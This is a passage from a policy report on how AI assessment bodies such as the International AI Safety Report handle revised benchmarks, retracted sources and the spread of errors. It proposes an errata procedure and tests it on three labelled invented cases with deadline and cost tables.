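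FrontierMath results had already appeared in the first key update of October 2025, and Transformer's newsletter article about that update, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), repeated them. Comparisons over time are now risky as well. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, but the 25 per cent in the February report is for a different set of problems.

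### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems, using 500 tasks that people had checked for fairness. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) that the checks had dealt with faults such as "incorrect grading of correct solutions".

Six months later OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the set. According to The Decoder, the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks (about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set). OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI.

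Tests that reject correct solutions make a score too low, while familiarity with the tasks makes it too high. The audit does not show which effect is larger for a given model, so an assessment body cannot publish a corrected score.

Bengio used SWE-bench Verified to measure programming ability in a chart of scores up to November 2025. He warned elsewhere in the chapter that training on test questions inflates results, but readers of the chart could not know that the warning applied to one of its lines. Epoch AI, which supplied the chart's data, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The body could add that rating to the chart.

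Replacing the benchmark doesn't show how inaccurate the old scores were. *Vibe Coding* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 80.0 per cent on the newer SWE-bench Pro, compared with 95.0 on SWE-bench Verified, and that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 69.2, compared with 88.6. The review attributes the gap to inflated scores, but harder tasks in the new benchmark could also explain it. Scores reported for the same benchmark may not be comparable either, since OpenAI ran its tests on a fixed subset of 477 tasks.

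### Papers that their publishers disown

Unlike most revised benchmarks, a disowned paper may leave nothing to cite. The discredited preprint on materials discovery from late 2024 claimed that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials. People had been citing the result for half a year when MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. MIT kept its inquiry confidential, so nobody who relied on the paper could tell whether any of it was sound. Assessors would have to delete any claim that rested on the paper alone.

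A retracted figure can be close to the corrected one. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted *The economic commitment of climate change*, a 2024 paper in which Kotz, Levermann and Wenz projected that climate change would cut world income by 19 per cent by mid-century. Faulty economic data for Uzbekistan had distorted the results. The researchers' revised estimate was 17 per cent, though with more uncertainty. By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had built the paper's estimates into scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate change. A bank that ran such a scenario has a loss figure that depends on the paper without citing it, so a citation search would miss it. The network is much better placed than the journal to warn that bank.

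The second *International AI Safety Report* may contain a similar case. It mentions research on using conversations with AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, the subject of the paper for which *Science* issued its expression of concern in 2026. That sentence would still be accurate if the paper were retracted, because the report says only that recent work "has explored" the idea. If the report had given the size of the effect, the sentence would now need a warning.

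### How the report's own text spreads

Sources give different dates for the 2026 report. It came out on 3 February 2026, but Bengio's website lists it under 6 February and the preprint is dated 24 February. The Australian government's page gives 3 February 2025, evidently the wrong year. That would place the second edition five days after the first. It would also make the two-hour time horizon seem a year older than it is, which could lead a reader to badly misjudge the pace of progress.

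The Australian government has a separate page for each edition and key update, all marked as updated on 1 June 2026. Neither its copy of the UK Government's 2025 edition nor its *First key update* (2025) explains what changed that day, so readers can't tell whether the government corrected a finding or only redesigned the page.

The Australian government's summary page, *Second key update* (2025), states that 12 companies "have published" AI safety frameworks in 2025. In the 2026 edition, Bengio counts 12 that "published or updated" a framework, so fewer than 12 may have published a new one. If he revised the figure, the Australian summary would need revising as well as the document it links to.

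The press release for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report departed further from the text. The Office of the Chair announced that AI systems could now complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", but left out that they succeed only about half the time on tasks of that length, and reliably only on much shorter ones. AAP kept the first version of the release online at a separate address from the reissued one, and a Japanese wire service also distributed the second version. A correction to the wording would have to reach all of these copies.

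One day after Bengio's report was published, a policy summary by Aryamehr Fattahi described it as "backed by over 30 countries". The report lists 29 nations, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU, whose role was to nominate advisers, and it disclaims any endorsement by governments. The slip is understandable, since the official texts repeat the phrase "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is easy to shorten wrongly. Giving separate numbers for countries and organisations would probably have prevented it.

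The UK Government's page for the 2025 edition creates a different confusion by describing the publication as "withdrawn", although the page now sends readers to the report's own website. In science, readers should no longer trust a withdrawn paper, so someone who sees only the first line could conclude that the government had disowned the report. "Moved" would have been a better word. The page also holds summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, which a translator or ministry may have saved long before the move.

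### Tracing sources and telling users

The basic tool for checking sources is a list of which version of each source the writers used and which statements depend on it. For the three revised sources, the 2026 report's list could look like this.

| Source | Version used | Where it appears in the report | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | First set, 170 tasks | Two 50 per cent figures, several 80 per cent figures, one chart | New tasks on 29 January 2026, penalty removed on 3 March |
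| FrontierMath | First version | Two scores, two forecasts, one chart | Corrected version on 12 June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Scores up to November 2025 | One chart | Audit in February 2026, rated "Flawed" in September |

The writers have to record their sources as they work, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards which of several figures on a changing web page they used. Hundreds of references would be too many to monitor closely, so a secretariat could start with those behind the summary, the charts and any number that governments are likely to quote.

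An ordinary citation doesn't identify which version of a source was used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) first presented METR's time horizons in March 2025. Its abstract now gives OpenAI's o3 a 50 per cent horizon of around 110 minutes, although METR did not add o3 to its results until 16 April. Bengio cites the paper by authors and year, which fits both versions. Preprint servers give each version a permanent identifier, which writers should cite instead of the general one. For a web page, they should save a dated copy. Epoch AI makes versions easier to identify by putting "v2" in the benchmark's name and keeping the first version available.

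Retraction alerts help with journal articles. Retraction Watch maintains a database of retracted papers, and some reference managers, such as Zotero, automatically check a user's library against it. These alerts would have caught the climate paper but missed all three revisions in the table, because METR and Epoch AI corrected their work without retracting a paper, and OpenAI stopped using a benchmark. For sources like these, someone has to read the change logs, perhaps once a month, or ask the organisations to notify them of changes. The International AI Safety Report could easily ask Epoch AI, since Anson Ho, one of the report's writers, works there.

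Telling users about corrections is harder, because a body usually knows only some of those who have quoted it. Its mailing list should include the 29 nations that nominated advisers, as well as translators, the news agencies that carried the press release and the hosts of republished copies. The Australian pages name the country's representative, Liming Zhu of the research agency CSIRO. The page for the 2025 edition offers e-mail alerts, but that page no longer changes, so the alerts won't tell subscribers about corrections on the new website.

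The notice should contain what a user needs to repair a document without reading the report again:

> The FrontierMath scores in our February 2026 report (GPT-5 about 25 per cent, o4-mini about 20 per cent) come from a version of the test with errors in 42 per cent of its problems. Corrected scores are higher. We recommend that anyone who has quoted our scores use Epoch AI's scores for version 2 instead and name the version. Our forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are for the old version, so they are not comparable with new scores. Our finding that AI systems are improving quickly at mathematics still stands.

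A body should send such notices sparingly, because government officials might stop reading them if most concerned changes smaller than the margin of error. METR's fix would justify a note in the online text but hardly an e-mail to 29 governments.

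## An errata procedure for AI assessments, tried on three cases

An assessment body can issue a correction quickly only if someone already has the authority to sign it. Neither AI body has a published rule on this. The published proposals for AI panels offer little help because they mostly concern approving reports rather than correcting them. The best time to settle the rules is before publication, when nobody knows whose sentences will need correcting.

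### Where claims go

An assessment body could take error reports at a single address run by staff, as the IPCC does, which creates a record of each report without publishing it before it has been checked. Critics could instead write to a chapter's authors, who know the subject best, but an author can ignore a letter, and afterwards nobody can prove that it arrived, as in the dispute over Georg Kaser's warning about the glaciers. A public page where anyone can post a complaint would save people from reporting the same mistake twice, but unchecked allegations would appear under the body's name.

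The IPCC asks people who report errors to identify themselves, but its form has no field specifically for evidence. An AI body would do better to ask for the exact sentence, the proposed correction and a link to the evidence, and to make names optional. An employee of an AI company may know that a figure about the employer is wrong but be unable to say so openly. If staff can check the evidence, they don't need to know who sent it.

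### Who decides and who signs

The authors can decide fastest, but they would be judging their own work. A secretariat is permanent and has less reason to defend the text, but its staff may lack the expertise. A UN secretariat would also face a political obstacle because, according to Oweke, governments meant the organisation's support for the panel to be administrative and left the report's content to the experts. A chair can settle disputes quickly, which suits the International AI Safety Report because its Chair already has the final say on wording, but he should not rule on sentences he wrote himself.

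Outside reviewers are slower and cost money, but critics are more likely to accept their rulings. Tucker and colleagues ask how the UN panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". The panel could demonstrate it by publishing outside reviewers' rulings against its own text. A body should appoint these reviewers in advance, because the IPCC found it hard to recruit experts case by case.

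Governments could also approve corrections, which would commit them to the new text. But under a consensus rule, a single government could keep a false sentence in place. In submissions to the IPCC in March 2026, India and Saudi Arabia rejected any alternative to consensus, and Saudi Arabia wanted discussions to continue or be postponed when governments didn't agree. The United Kingdom asked for votes, but only on procedural issues. A member of the IPCC's Bureau pointed out that the rules don't cover what happens if governments fail to agree on a summary.

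Some IPCC members would like corrections to be rarer still. The IPCC's *Ad Hoc Group on Lessons Learned from the Sixth Assessment Cycle* (2024) lists a review of the error protocol "to avoid major changes to approved SPMs" (summaries for policymakers) among its topics. The list records individual views, not a consensus. The concern is reasonable where governments negotiated the wording, but they did not negotiate either AI report, so a correction would not upset an agreement between them.

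The AI bodies should therefore inform governments of corrections without asking their permission. A day's notice would be polite, but governments could use it to apply pressure. The UN panel can list its corrections in its updates to the General Assembly.

### Deadlines

A single deadline for all errors, like the IPCC's two months, is simple because nobody has to argue about how serious a mistake is. But it gives a misspelt reference the same priority as a wrong number that ministers are quoting. Deadlines based on severity direct effort to the mistakes that can do the most harm, but busy staff may be tempted to grade a reported error as minor to gain time. Publishing the grade with the result discourages this.

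A body also has to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. At the IPCC, a missed deadline has no consequences. Forcing a decision by the deadline would produce bad decisions. A compromise is to mark the disputed sentence "under review" in the online text once the deadline passes, so that readers at least know about the delay.

### What the public sees

The shortest correction log lists only errata. A fuller one also shows the old and new wording, the severity, the reason for the change, who signed it, and the dates on which the body received and closed the claim. The two dates take almost no effort to record and let anyone calculate how long corrections take, which outsiders cannot do for the IPCC. The log could also include open claims, but listing a claim before staff have first looked at it only publicises an allegation.

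The hardest choice is whether to publish rejected claims. Publishing them takes work and gives attention to people who may not deserve it. If the body keeps them private, it has to answer the same complaint repeatedly, and someone like Nic Lewis never learns why the IPCC did not change its climate sensitivity figure. It seems best to publish one reply for each disputed sentence, however many people complained about it, and only count the claims that identify no sentence or give no evidence.

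### One possible procedure

The following procedure is an illustration, which neither AI body has adopted. It uses the severity scale from low to high described earlier.

1. A claimant sends the form to a single address, and staff acknowledge it within one working day.
2. A corrections editor on the staff grades the claim and gives it a number.
3. The section's lead writer and a checker who did not work on the report separately compare the sentence with its source.
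4. If they agree that it is wrong, the editor signs a correction of low or medium severity and the chair signs a high one. If they agree that it is right, the editor publishes a reply.
5. If they disagree, or if the chair wrote the sentence, one of three outside reviewers decides. The writer may add a short dissent but cannot block the correction.
6. Governments receive the result at the same time as everyone else. If a deadline passes, the editor marks the sentence "under review".

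The deadlines run in calendar days from the arrival of the claim.

| Severity | Holding statement | Decision if the checkers agree | Decision if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 30 days | 45 days |
| Medium | Only if the claim is in the press | 14 days | 28 days |
| High | Within 24 hours | 3 days | 10 days |

The three cases that follow are invented. All concern an imaginary AI assessment published on Monday 1 February 2027.

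### A unit slip in a chapter

On Tuesday 9 March an engineer reports that a chapter puts a data centre's power demand at 300 kilowatts. The cited source gives 300 megawatts, a thousand times as much. Nothing in the summary depends on the figure, so the editor grades the claim as medium.

The writer and the checker confirm the slip on Thursday. The checker then searches the chapter for other uses of the number and finds a sentence comparing the data centre's demand with that of 250 homes. The writer had divided the wrong figure by 1.2 kilowatts per home, and the correct number is 250,000 homes. The editor publishes one erratum for both sentences on Monday 15 March, six days after the claim arrived and eight days before the deadline.

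The IPCC might be just as quick. Its support staff could treat the wrong unit as a typographical error and correct it within days, although no rule requires them to. The error in the second sentence is harder to call typographical, because someone calculated with the wrong number. The authors would probably have to write an erratum, and they have no deadline for that.

### A wrong headline figure before a summit

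The summary states that 48 per cent of large companies let AI agents spend money without human approval. At 10 a.m. on Monday 7 June, three days before a summit of governments, a critic posts the original survey online. It found that 18 per cent allowed this and another 30 per cent planned to. The writers had added the two figures together.

The editor opens the survey, sees that the critic is probably right and issues a holding statement at 4 p.m. warning readers not to use the figure. The statement goes to the summit's organisers as well as to governments. On Tuesday the writer and the checker confirm the mistake and also find it in the press release and the translated summaries. At 5 p.m. the chair publishes an acknowledgement and an erratum that changes "nearly half" to "fewer than one in five". The process has taken 31 hours.

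Under the IPCC protocol, the authors would have to correct the chapter before anyone could approve a new summary. Even the 15 days that governments had to object in 2024 would have been too long for this summit. If the authors disputed both corrections to the end, the time limits would add up to 16 months.

Responding within 31 hours does not solve every problem. Delegates may have already negotiated a declaration that includes the words "nearly half" and have no time to clear new wording with their capitals. If the writer and the checker disagree, the outside reviewer has until 17 June, a week after the summit opens, to decide, and delegates have only the holding statement in the meantime. Someone who wanted to embarrass the body could also send a plausible claim of error three days before every summit. Checking the source first protects against false claims about numbers, but less so against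 complaints about judgements, so the editor should reply to those without issuing a warning.

### A source that changes after publication

The assessment reports that recorded cases of AI-assisted fraud doubled in a year, from 600 to 1,200. On Monday 1 March, one month after publication, the research group that counted the cases finds 300 duplicates in the second year's count and lowers it to 900. The rise was 50 per cent, so "doubled" is wrong.

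Nobody sends a claim, but staff notice the change on Monday 5 April during their monthly check of the most important sources. The editor grades the error as medium because the sentence appears only in a chapter. The erratum comes out on 13 April, eight days after staff noticed the change and 43 days after the research group announced it. The editor logs it as a corrected mistake rather than new evidence and names the source.

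Most of the delay came before the procedure started. Checking every week would shorten it but would take about four times as much work. Asking the research group to e-mail when it changes its data would take no extra work.

The IPCC's definition would probably exclude this inherited error, though its practice has been looser. The case is harder if the source changed before the assessment came out. In *A Tip from an IPCC Insider*, Pielke alleges that the IPCC's latest Synthesis Report made a false claim about strong tropical cyclones because its authors misread a paper and overlooked a major correction to it. Pielke is a long-standing critic of the IPCC, and this is only his account. If he is right, checking every source behind the summary shortly before publication could have caught the correction.

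| Case | Time taken | Limit if the checkers disagree | IPCC limit if nobody disputes the error | IPCC limits if authors dispute it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit slip | 6 days | 28 days | None | 8 months |
| Headline figure | 31 hours | 10 days | None | 16 months |
| Corrected source | 8 days after discovery | 28 days | Probably excluded | 8 months, if accepted |

The comparison favours the invented procedure, because the invented cases assume that everyone replies to e-mails promptly. An AI body might have to lengthen its deadlines, as the IPCC did, although it has fewer people to consult and does not have to wait for governments' approval.

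### Hundreds of claims in a week

A campaign group, or one person with a language model, could send a body hundreds of claims within days. The closest precedent is comments on drafts. In the March 2026 submissions to the IPCC, India wrote that the editors who oversee the review should not be responsible for the growing volume of comments, and that authors needed more time.

Suppose 400 claims arrive in one week. In 150 of them, the quoted sentence does not appear in the report, and the form returns these automatically with a request to quote the text. The other 250 concern only 40 sentences. Staff need about 21 hours to read these 250 claims at five minutes each, and the writers and checkers need 120 hours to examine the 40 sentences at three hours each. The total is 141 hours, or nearly four working weeks for one person, compared with 750 hours if each of the 250 claims were examined separately.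 Grouping claims by sentence also means that sending the same complaint many times has no added effect.

Simple software can match quoted sentences. Letting an AI model reject claims would be faster, but a critic would ask whether a company's model had rejected a complaint about that company. IPCC members are also wary of AI in their own work. Finland wants formal rules for its use, and Russia and Saudi Arabia insist that it must not be authoritative. A model could suggest which claims belong together, as long as a person reads each group.

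Machine-written claims are most troublesome when they cite invented studies, because looking for a paper that does not exist can take longer than writing the claim. Requiring a link and a quoted passage moves some of that work to the sender. Hurried staff will dismiss some valid claims, so someone else should later check a random sample of the dismissals. If one dismissal in 20 was wrong, a sample of 30 would have about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one mistake.

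The procedure would still let a hostile sender fill the report with "under review" marks, because the team could not examine 40 sentences within 14 days alongside its other work. The chair could suspend the automatic marks for up to 30 days and announce this publicly. The suspension would give the body an excuse to ignore a valid complaint, so it should not cover claims graded as high.

### A government that objects

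A government may object to a correction, for instance one that raises the number of cyberattacks attributed to its country. Under the illustrative procedure, it can send evidence like any other claimant and receives a published answer. Without delaying the correction, the body could also print the government's objection beside the new text, as the founding rules of the International AI Safety Report allow for dissenting advisers.

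This stops a government from vetoing a correction but not from retaliating. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report until it has a suitable long-term international home. If Britain objected to a correction, the editor handling it would be working in a British government institute. The chair should therefore be able to publish corrections on the report's own website without the secretariat's help. Members of the UN panel depend on the General Assembly for reappointment, and no errata rule can protect them from that.

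### After the authors have left

The UN panel's present members serve only until 2029, and corrections can come much later. On the IPCC's *Errata & Citations* page, the list for the 2021 volume on physical science is now dated 7 October 2025, while an earlier copy was dated July 2022. People also leave their posts while a report is being prepared. According to Bengio, the two advisers to the Chair of the 2026 International AI Safety Report held that post only for the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants.

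The body should name a substitute for each lead writer on the day of publication. If neither the writer nor the substitute replies within five days, or within one day for a high-severity claim, the outside reviewer takes the writer's place. The reviewer can correct a wrong date or unit by checking the source, but will have trouble with a confidence level, because the reasons for it may exist only in the memory of the people who chose it. A short note on the reasons behind each judgement in the summary would help, but writers would have to produce it just when they are busiest.

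### An error that helps the critics

Some corrections support people who accuse the body of exaggerating, which may give staff a further reason to wait, as the IPCC's leaders did over the glaciers. Every correction has the same deadlines, and anyone can use the log to compare how long the body took over corrections that made a risk look smaller and those that made it look larger.

The log can also reveal bias in the report. Suppose it lists ten serious corrections, and nine made AI look less dangerous. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. But critics who suspect exaggeration search for it and find more of it than of understatement, so the split alone is weak evidence of bias. Once a year the body could have an outsider check 100 randomly chosen sentences, which would give a fairer estimate of the bias than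 complaints do.

### What it costs

The IPCC applied its protocol about once a month in the first two years. An AI body with a public form might receive 100 claims a year. The hours below are assumptions.

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| 30 unusable claims at 15 minutes | 7.5 |
| 50 low-severity claims at 3 hours | 150 |
| 15 medium-severity claims at 12 hours | 180 |
| 5 high-severity claims at 40 hours | 200 |
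| Monthly check of 60 sources at 10 minutes each | 120 |
| Total | 657.5 |

That is about two-fifths of a full-time post of 1,600 hours. One week of mass claims would add about a fifth. If a full post costs $150,000 a year, the procedure costs about $62,000. The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC after the glacier affair under a $950,000 contract, enough to fund the procedure for about 15 years. But the review covered far more than errors, and it might have been needed even with an errata procedure.

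The average doesn't reflect the hardest part, which is handling high-severity claims. Each one needs 40 hours of work within three days, so at least two people must be able to drop everything else, possibly over a weekend. Writers who have other jobs can't promise that all year, but they could probably promise it for the first month after publication and the week before each summit. The body could publish those dates so that critics know to expect slower answers at other times.
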